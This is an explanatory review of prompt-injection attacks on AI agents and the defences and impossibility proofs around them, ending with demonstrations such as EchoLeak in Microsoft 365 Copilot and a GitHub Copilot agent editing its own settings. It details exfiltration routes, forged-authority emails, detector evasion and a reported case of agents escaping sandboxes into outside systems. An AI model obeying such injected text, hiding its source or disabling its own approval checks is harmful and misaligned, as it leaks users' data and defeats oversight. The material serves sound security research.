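*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built on the idea that some kinds of data can't hold an instruction. The quarantined model may pass the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a set the developer wrote in advance, but no free text. Any list of values it passes has to be short, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

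A shopping agent, for example, has to use customer reviews, and any reviewer can plant an instruction. The quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. A second agent arranges meetings by email and receives the other person's suggestions as choices from a fixed set of time slots.

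The third agent fixes software bugs that strangers report. Its quarantined model reads the report and returns the bug's category, its likely difficulty, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Another model, which never sees the report, examines that code and writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge then picks one by number.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
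|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each attack was a single fixed text, which would normally be weak evidence of how a system would hold up against a determined attacker. Here the protection comes mainly from the design, since no wording of the review can reach the privileged model. The design is less useful for tasks where numbers are a poor substitute for the text. A meeting time can be picked from a fixed list without losing information, but a category and some line numbers leave out the explanations in a bug report. Jacob and colleagues also needed a lot of trial and error to find a workable format for the bug reports, and a developer would have to repeat that work for each new kind of task.

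Text withheld from the privileged model can still reach it later. The scheduling agent copies the meeting's description into the calendar without showing it to the privileged model, but it reads the calendar when it arranges the next meeting. Unless the software records that an outsider wrote the description, the privileged model will then receive it as the user's own data.

### Six design patterns

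In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and elsewhere group designs like these into six patterns. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern makes the agent less general. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

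| Pattern | Restriction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't use anything it retrieves |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | An attacker can change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a constrained answer | A malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice |
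| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted values only by name | The values may be false |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | An attacker can change the content of a planned email |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Documents fetched in the meantime may contain injections |

The last pattern mainly addresses direct prompt injection. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to grant a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the software then removes the customer's message, including the instruction, before the model writes the quote.

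The map-reduce pattern can leave only a small risk. For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file gets a wrong "yes", which its author could also have achieved by submitting a fake invoice.

### Two rules of thumb

Many developers will never build an interpreter or label their data. In June 2025, Willison offered them a simpler test, which he named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data, because an outsider can use injected text to make it collect something private and send it away. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The email assistant has all three, but an assistant that reads the same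 mail and can only display summaries to its user can't send data out, as long as the display doesn't load links or images from outside.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) covered that November, is broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. Because the rule includes changes as well as communication, it covers attacks that steal nothing, like the resignation letter in OpenAI's test. An agent that follows the rule can still do harm. For example, one that reads web pages and posts on a public forum, but has no access to private data, might follow instructions in a web page about what to post.

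Both rules also require the developer to recognise every way data can leave the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. The machine first has to look up the other computer's name, and whoever runs the name's domain can see the lookup. An injection in a code file contained instructions to read secret keys and put them in the name passed to `ping`.

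### Asking the user

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on a person when the software can't decide, so their protection then depends on that person's attention. CaMeL's developers warn of "user fatigue", in which people who face constant requests start approving everything. Beurer-Kellner et al. and Costa et al. share this concern. Willison points out that expertise doesn't prevent such lapses, since the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged.

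These warnings rest on experience with older security prompts and on anecdotes, not on measurements of how often an agent's users approve a harmful action. Some evidence comes from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that in two of them the system had failed to allow for human error.

Even a careful user may not know enough to decide whether to approve an action. In the CaMeL example, a request that shows the unfamiliar address helps only if the user knows Bob's addresses or takes the time to ask him. A request with only the text "send email?" doesn't help. It's therefore better to ask users rarely and about specific facts, which is one reason to use labels and policies to handle routine cases first.

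### What stays open

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to their manager. FIDES can guarantee that the message goes only to the manager, but not that the summary is accurate, because the quarantined model that writes it reads the attacker's text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the model to produce an empty summary. An email could also get the model to report a wrong delivery date. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of anything an outsider wrote. Jacob and colleagues also exclude false information from their guarantee.

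False values can also change what a permitted action does. In the CaMeL example, an attacker could change the document's title instead of Bob's address, and Bob would then receive the wrong file. The readers label stops this only if Bob isn't allowed to see that file, so he could still be sent one he didn't ask for.

A plan fixed in advance is of little use when the agent can't know the next step until it has read something, such as a web page. *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 60 such tasks in shopping, programming and daily life, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks.

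CaMeL's privileged model once wrote a program that got around this restriction. In Garby and colleagues' tests, the user told the model to read a file and follow the instructions precisely. Its program read the instructions one at a time and had a branch ready for every tool, which made the agent flexible again but also vulnerable. With CaMeL's policies off, two attacks succeeded that a fixed plan would normally have stopped.

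Agents that are each protected can also be insecure when connected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, without policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that searched the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the pasted text as part of its user's instructions and added the email to its plan.

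The researchers' repair gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the repair. The benchmark's standard attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, though an attacker who knew about it could. The repaired system completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

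Finally, the policy itself may be wrong. An employee can follow the rule "Do not share sensitive data", but a program can enforce it only if someone has defined exactly which data is sensitive and what counts as sharing. The right policy also changes with each request. A model could translate the user's request into a policy, but the system's security would then depend on a model's judgement again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the reliable translation of ordinary language into enforceable rules as an unsolved research problem.

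A correct policy protects data only if the system enforces it correctly. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition holds, CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the change happens. Otherwise the variable stays unlabeled, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. The other leak is in the software around the interpreter, which retries a failed plan without tracking what the failure reveals. Each retry can disclose one more bit of a secret. Both leaks are harder to exploit because an outsider can't ordinarily write the plan, but they make CaMeL's guarantee weaker than its design suggests. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and a machine-checked proof that rules out this class of flaw.

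### What products use

Claude Code has simpler protections than CaMeL or FIDES. By 2026 it combined permission rules, an optional sandbox and a model that assesses proposed actions. The permission rules determine which commands need approval, and the sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what commands can reach. Both are ordinary software that doesn't follow instructions in injected text. However, an attacker may be able to mislead the assessing model along with the agent. Microsoft has published FIDES as research code with a tutorial.

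According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents typically fall back on the operating system's permissions. These control access to files and networks but can't distinguish an email the user requested from one prompted by injected text.

Sandboxes can also have gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs during internal evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, with no outside attacker directing them. The sandboxes restricted direct internet connections, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside requests on their behalf.

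## What has been proved about the limits of prevention

OpenAI and David C of the NCSC both doubt that a full fix is possible, but neither has offered a proof. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove that it is impossible. Their theorems apply only to systems that meet certain assumptions, which exclude many possible systems, so the question is less settled than the papers' titles suggest.

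### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a filter in front of a model can recognise every prompt that would make the model produce something harmful. Their main example is a jailbreak, in which a user seeks forbidden information, but a company that scans incoming email for injections uses the same kind of filter. They proved that if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models that no filter can protect if the filter runs much faster than the model.

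A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve, however many computers the solver has. In the classic version, the maker multiplies two large primes *p* and *q* to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and publishes *n* and *r*. The solution is:

*s* = *r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

To find it, the solver squares *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. The maker knows the primes and can therefore take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker gets the same answer by dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculating 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a far larger *t*. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut,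 but cryptographers have assumed this for decades.

In their proof, Ball and colleagues start with a generator of ordinary, harmless prompts, which uses random numbers to pick each token. They replace those numbers with a harmful instruction locked inside a puzzle, which looks like random bits to anyone who hasn't solved it. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless one. They then build on an existing model to construct one that recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the instruction. Given a normal prompt, the new model finds nothing hidden and almost always behaves like the original. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can do barely better than guess which prompts contain one.

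According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the theorem limits the filter to *t*ᵋ steps when the model takes *t* steps, where *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *ε* is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter is limited to a million. This condition describes how the two running times grow, so it doesn't determine whether the theorem applies to a filter that uses a hundredth of its model's compute. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), points out that Llama Guard 4, one of Meta's filters, has around 12 billion parameters and that the leading models are significantly larger. It isn't clear that this difference in size meets the theorem's condition.

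A second limitation is that the researchers built the vulnerable model for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. The 2026 version adds a better argument. A regulator or other outside body that imposes a filter can't inspect the models it guards, so its filter has to work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. This argument is persuasive against a universal filter, but it has much less force against a company that filters email for its own assistant, since the theorem gives no reason to think that the assistant would search a supplier's email for a puzzle and solve it.

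Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) interprets the result more broadly, saying it should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The 2026 version of the paper also includes small experiments in which a sizeable share of known jailbreaks got past two open filters, but those filters would be weak even if the theorem were false.

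Ball and colleagues also proved that a filter that checks a model's answers can miss harmful ones even if it has more computing power than the model, provided that the harm is hard to recognise. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to judge. Harm is often easy to judge in an agent's tool calls. A program can compare a recipient's address with a list of contacts without solving a hard problem, so the theorem does not apply to policies like CaMeL's. Neither this result nor the one about prompts covers changes to the model's training or filters with access to its internals. A filter as powerful as the model is exempt only from the result about prompts.

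### Filters that rewrite the text

A filter can also rewrite a prompt to make it safe instead of blocking it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such filter can have all three of these properties: it gives similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), it leaves safe prompts unchanged, and everything it outputs is safe.

Suppose each prompt is a point on a line, its position is its danger score, and anything below 1 is safe. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 1 unchanged, and that prompt is not safe. If danger rises steeply enough past that point, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe after filtering.

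Text isn't continuous, however. Bhatt and colleagues deal with this by drawing a continuous surface through the actual prompts, so the point where the filter fails may not correspond to anything a person could type. They also have a version that doesn't assume continuity, in which a complete filter must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A filter does this when it removes the injection from a poisoned email and leaves the same text as the clean email, which is what its owner wants.

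The researchers say their result doesn't cover training, new architectures, blocklists, classifiers that reject a prompt, output checks or human review. These include nearly every defence in use.

### Shared embeddings and the source of a token

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, independent researchers Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that perfect prevention is impossible inside any model that embeds instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them.

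They define success as "semantic-faithful control". An outsider's text may affect whether the model refuses, calls a tool or writes to memory, but only through what the text means. How the text is encoded should make no difference. If *s* is the trusted instructions, *u* and *u′* are two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and *C* gives the probabilities of these decisions, then the model must satisfy:

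*C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u′*)

For example, an email in plain text and the same email in base64 should lead to the same decisions.

Their argument starts with how well anyone could tell, from one of the model's internal vectors, whether it came from a trusted source. That depends on the total variation distance between the vectors that trusted text produces (*P*) and those that untrusted text produces (*Q*):

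TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If trusted and untrusted vectors are equally common, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability:

error = ½ (1 − TV)

Suppose there are only two possible vectors, A and B. Trusted text produces A 80% of the time, and untrusted text produces A 30% of the time. TV is ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the error is 25%. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for B, which is wrong for 20% of trusted text and 30% of untrusted text.

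Single tokens clearly overlap, because a word has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages, using three tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens). Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages. The overlap in token frequencies, which equals 1 − TV, was 0.52 to 0.55, so by the formula the best guess about who wrote a single token would be wrong 26% to 27% of the time.

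In a model's later layers, however, each token's vector also contains information about the tokens before it, including role markers. Pant and colleagues assume, without proof, that trusted and untrusted vectors still overlap there. They dismiss role markers as forgeable, but an application can prevent forgery by reserving its marker tokens, and the full sequence then determines exactly who wrote what. Whether the model uses that information well has to be tested by experiment, and Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs markers in four open models is better evidence on this than the theorem.

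Pant and colleagues examined the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. The distance between the two groups rose from 0.61 at the first layer they measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. They interpret this as partial separation that the model fails to maintain. But they used a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy, which can be small even when two distributions don't overlap, so their figures can't be used in the error formula and don't confirm the assumption.

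### From "not certified" to "violated"

The rest of the proof starts from the facts that untrusted text contributes to the attention sum behind every decision and that training covers only a finite number of the endless ways to encode a given meaning. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on an encoding the model has never seen. This conclusion is correct, and it applies to anything learned from examples.

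The proof's conclusion that the required equality fails for some unseen encoding doesn't follow. A model might handle every unseen encoding correctly even if no one has certified that it would. Someone might also certify it by analysing its weights, which the proof rules out only by assuming that finite training is the sole safeguard.

Some real models have violated the property. Pant and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Zou and colleagues added meaningless strings of tokens to harmful requests, and models that had refused the requests then complied. This does not show that every possible model must violate the property.

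The property is also a poor match for prompt injection. An assistant that forwards the customer's invoice however the supplier phrases the request has perfect semantic-faithful control, even though the attacker controls it completely. An assistant that books a meeting when the request is in plain text but asks for confirmation when it is in base64 violates the property without obeying anyone it shouldn't. Even a change in the probability of a tool call from 2.00% to 2.01% would break the equality. Most real models probably break it in this way, but that wouldn't help an attacker.

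Pant and colleagues also tried five well-known attack techniques on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using a system prompt for a financial service. Both models refused all five. Some answers changed in length, framing or wording, which the researchers take as a sign that injected text reaches the relevant part of the computation. They concede that this doesn't violate their property, because the models still refused.

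They exclude three kinds of architecture from the theorem:

- models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a restricted interface
- models that block attention from untrusted positions to the parts that make decisions
- systems in which software outside the model decides on tool calls, routing and memory

The last group includes CaMeL and FIDES, so the theorem does not apply to the strongest defences available. Pant and colleagues also count ASIDE as an early example of the separation they recommend. But a model with ASIDE still followed some of the fixed injections in Hermon and colleagues' tests, so an architecture that falls outside an impossibility theorem can still be insecure.

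### Two situations the agent cannot tell apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, and recognising the request as a request doesn't help it find out.

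They borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It holds that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it may flow (the "transmission principle").

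Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an agent's actions. In the supplier's email, the sender of the request is the supplier, the receiver is an outside address, the subject is the customer, the information is an invoice, and the transmission principle is whatever the user has authorised. An attacker succeeds by giving the agent a false value for one of these parameters. For example, the attacker can falsify the sender with text that imitates a system message, or the transmission principle with a made-up approval.

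Their proof compares two states of the world. In *w*⁺, the department head approved the refund and paying it is right. In *w*⁻, an attacker invented the approval and paying is wrong. Suppose that everything the agent can observe, including the results of any checks, is identical in both. Whatever rule the agent uses, it pays with the same probability *p* in each state. The chance that it carries out the attack in *w*⁻ is *p*, and the chance that it blocks the genuine request in *w*⁺ is 1 − *p*, so:

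*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

So at least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. An agent that always decides the same way will get one of the two cases wrong every time.

This proof applies equally to a human clerk with the same information and to a model that separates instructions from data perfectly, because nothing in it depends on language models.

The total harm from this trade-off depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each one does. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 of these indistinguishable messages, of which 1 is an attack and 999 are genuine. Refusing a genuine request does 1 unit of harm. The table gives the expected total harm for two values of the harm from obeying an attack.

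| Policy | Attack costs 500 | Attack costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 500 | 2,000 |
| Act half the time | 749.5 | 1,499.5 |
| Never act | 999 | 999 |

If acting on the one false request causes a loss of 500, the agent should always act and accept the loss. At 2,000, it should never act, even though 999 of the 1,000 requests are genuine. Acting at random minimizes the loss only when always acting and never acting lose the same amount, which here happens at 999.

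Attackers can also change the numbers. If the agent always acts, it becomes a more attractive target. With two attacks in 1,000 messages, each causing a loss of 500, always acting loses 1,000 and never acting loses 998, so never acting becomes the better policy.

A check that separates the two states can beat both policies. If asking the department head adds a loss of 0.1 units per message and always gets a truthful answer, 1,000 checks add a loss of 100 units. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian likewise note that their theorem no longer applies once a trusted verifier can tell the agent whether the action is appropriate. They don't prove that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment, but they predict that such pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy. Their reason is that attackers can invent an open-ended range of situations, while each method of verification covers only some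 of them. The prediction is plausible, but it depends partly on how many checks developers build in.

### Experiments with false authority

To test detectors on this kind of attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which claimed in one version that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, and in the other merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained typical injection wording.

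PromptGuard and its successor had to tell the two versions apart. Their AUROCs, the same ranking score that Gupta and Tembey used, were 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5. The detectors received only the email, but they also needed to know what the user had authorised. This is a fair criticism of relying on such detectors alone, and a better-trained detector with the same input would still lack that information.

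In the next experiment, Llama-3.3-70B and its SecAlign version had a tool for sending email. In half of the cases, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the models should have sent no emails. In the other half, the user had authorised replies, so the models should have sent them in close to 100% of cases.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Replies allowed, neutral email | Replies allowed, false claim |
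|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Training against injections made the model much worse at respecting the user's limits. The researchers suggest that SecAlign learned to resist obvious injection patterns, or that its training conflicted with a system prompt that allowed some actions only under certain conditions. But the false claim added only three or four percentage points to the failure rate. Both models failed mostly by ignoring what the user had asked for, with or without an attack.

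SecAlign was also worse at reporting injections. On 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier competition, neither model sent any email. When told to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

The highest success rate came from an adaptive attack on an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another copy of the model, with access to the assistant's system prompt, wrote the emails and revised each one after feedback from a judge. It had three independent runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, while the emails from the earlier dataset had succeeded 0.67% of the time. Most of the gain came before any revision, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

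The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The assistant identified emails with unsupported claims of authority as injections, but it treated the same claims as instructions when they appeared to be in the user's own words.

The best emails written against Claude also worked on other models without changes. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 92.6%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 89.3% and GPT-5.4 at 63.3%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

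The set-up favoured the attacker because the system prompt told the assistant to send email directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, which removed the simplest way to resolve the ambiguity. A real email program could also look for the quoted message in the user's sent mail. The 96.7% therefore measures what happens when an agent has to trust unverified text, and doesn't show that verification would fail. Any use of the email tool counted as success, and many of the scenarios involved routine confirmations, so the figure is weak evidence of how much damage an attacker could do.

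Attacks that used only persuasion, with no forged quotes or claims of prior agreement, rarely worked on Claude. They succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the researchers treat this result as qualitative.

Two other tests involved no attacker, and both suggest that better information helps. In one, a user put an agent in charge of a limited task, and the agent then received a request outside that task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no history of working with the sender, and 7.0% after a series of legitimate requests. The rate fell less for GPT-5.4 (from 36.2% to 24.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro (from 32.2% to 24.2%).

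In the other, a colleague's email combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Users often won't state their limits so clearly, but these failures were avoidable.

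### Proofs that a defence works

Other researchers have proved guarantees for particular designs. Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL, built an interpreter that closes them, and proved that the interpreter satisfies a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer will see the same results with the same probabilities. The theorem covers agents that write their own code, but it doesn't cover what someone might learn from whether a program finishes.

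In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) argues that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free, for example, reveals private data on purpose. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and the same software checks but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the twin. By this definition, an injection that gets the assistant to reveal a password reset code causes a leak, but one that only gets it to reveal free times that any genuine meeting request would have revealed does not.

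Dongol's main theorem is about a "fence", in which the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use when the agent first reads untrusted text. For example, an agent might look up its user's account number, read an email and show a summary. The email tells the agent to fetch a web address that contains the number. With the fence, the agent may still try, but the software refuses and the attacker sees nothing. A computer has checked the proof. The theorem holds whatever text the attacker writes and however readily the model obeys, as long as each injection triggers a single tool call and the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secrets or on how the software responds.

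If the software withdraws the agent's tools only after the agent has read an email, an injection in that email can use the tools before they are withdrawn. Human approval has a similar weakness if the user approves "the next email" instead of an exact message, because an attacker can use that approval to send a different email. Approving the exact text prevents this when the attacker sees only the messages, but one who can also observe their timing may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

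The guarantee covers only leaks, not harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as sending the resignation letter in OpenAI's test. It also excludes groups of agents, agents that choose each step as they go, and tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine the attacker runs. The theorem doesn't measure how much usefulness the agent loses under the restrictions. An agent that loses its email tool when it reads a message, for example, can't reply to that message. Dongol points out that software that refused every tool call would also be relatively secure.

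*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that uses an automated theorem prover to check each of an agent's actions against safety rules written by people. The paper proves that if the starting state obeys the rules and every approved action preserves them, every later state obeys them too. But the proof assumes that the system has faithfully translated the intent behind an action from ordinary language into logic, which is the hard part and which the paper calls an active research problem.

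### Proof, argument and observation

The table lists separately what each of the three main papers proves, what its authors claim more broadly, and what they observed in experiments.

| Paper | Proved | Argued | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | If time-lock puzzles exist, some specially built models defeat every much faster filter | Filters outside a model can't make it safe | Two open filters missed many known jailbreaks |
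| Pant and colleagues | Overlapping vectors don't reveal their source perfectly, and finite training doesn't certify unseen encodings | Perfect prevention is impossible in models with shared embeddings | Instructions and user messages share much of their vocabulary, and two models refused five attacks |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | An agent with identical information in two cases can't get both right | Such cases will become common as agents gain autonomy | Forged authority usually worked on agents with no way to check it |

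None of these theorems shows that every useful agent must sometimes obey an outsider. The proof about indistinguishable situations comes closest to a general limit, but it is compatible with Dongol's guarantee. An agent behind a fence never acts on the refund email after reading it, so *p* is zero. The agent avoids the one attack in 1,000 but also turns away the 999 genuine requests.

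## How researchers build a demonstration and what it proves

Because none of the theorems shows whether a particular product is vulnerable, researchers test this with demonstrations, which are working attacks on real or realistic systems.

### Starting with one word

Some early demonstrations were close to jokes. In March 2023, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, hid a line on his web page asking Bing's chatbot to call him a time travel expert, and reported that it did. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University had hidden a request for the word "cow" on his page, and later found the word in a text GPT-4 wrote about him. The requests were harmless and the results easy to interpret, because a profile of a computer scientist would not otherwise mention a cow.

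Insinuator's *stealing emails via prompt injections* (2025) describes an attack on Shortwave, an email program with an AI assistant, that began the same way. After a few failed attempts, the researchers sent an email asking any AI that summarised it to include the word "duck", and the assistant did. They then developed the email in stages, and one early version got the assistant to list the functions it could use. The final versions worked even if the user never interacted with the malicious email. The attack still depended on getting past Google's spam filter, because Shortwave also treats as spam whatever Google marks as spam.

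A harmful attack needs a place where an outsider can put text, a reason for the model to read it, access to something valuable, and a way for the model to act or send information out. A researcher also needs visible, harmless proof that the attack worked. The "duck" email had the place, the reason and the proof. Most of the remaining work in a demonstration is finding out what the model can access and what it can do with that access.

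### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats, then adding relevant passages to the model's context window. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's account.

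The researchers put their injection in an email to an employee, whose inbox accepts mail from strangers. Microsoft used a detector to keep injections away from the model. The researchers worded the email as instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the detector let it through.

Copilot would read the email only if its search retrieved it. The researchers assumed that the search compares embeddings, so that a question retrieves passages with a similar meaning. They wrote one long email divided into sections, each introduced as a guide to a common workplace topic such as staff leave, so that questions on various topics would retrieve part of it. They had also considered changing characters at random in copies of the text, which would give the copies different embeddings while leaving them readable to the model. In a trial with one of OpenAI's embedding models, this lowered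 the similarity between a text and its copy to as little as 0.7, where identical texts score 1. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and the long email was simpler and worked.

Once Copilot retrieved the email, the model read it alongside the user's chat history and any internal documents the search had found. The email contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information.

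Getting that information out was harder, because Copilot couldn't send email itself. The researchers had the model write a web link whose address contained the stolen data, since the owner of a web server can see every address visitors request. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links written in a less common notation. At this stage the user still had to click the link.

The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because browsers request images automatically. The browser blocked the request because Microsoft allowed Copilot's page to load images only from approved domains. So the researchers searched those domains for a service that would fetch an outside address. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and another in Teams that didn't require this. The browser sent its request to the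 Teams service, which then requested an address on the researchers' server that contained the data.

The user only had to ask Copilot about one of the topics in the email. The researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the user didn't have to open the email or click anything, but it couldn't affect someone who never used Copilot. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of where the instructions had come from.

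Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025 and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious use. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes two changes. Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in certain contexts. The second change can keep an injection from reaching the model, but Copilot may then miss relevant information. Neither change helps the model recognise that the sender has no authority over it.

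Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that adversaries could weaponise against a language-model application. Reddy and Gujral write that earlier attacks were largely considered theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. But Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, so it wasn't a breach either. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia also claims, more narrowly and more defensibly, that in earlier attacks either the user had to point the chatbot to a malicious document or the attacker could extract only very limited data.

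### GitHub Copilot and its own settings

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack on programmers who use Copilot in Microsoft's editor VS Code. Copilot's agent mode could change and save files in a project folder without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental option that turned off all requests for approval. The standard version of the editor included this option, so the agent could edit the file to give itself permission to run commands.

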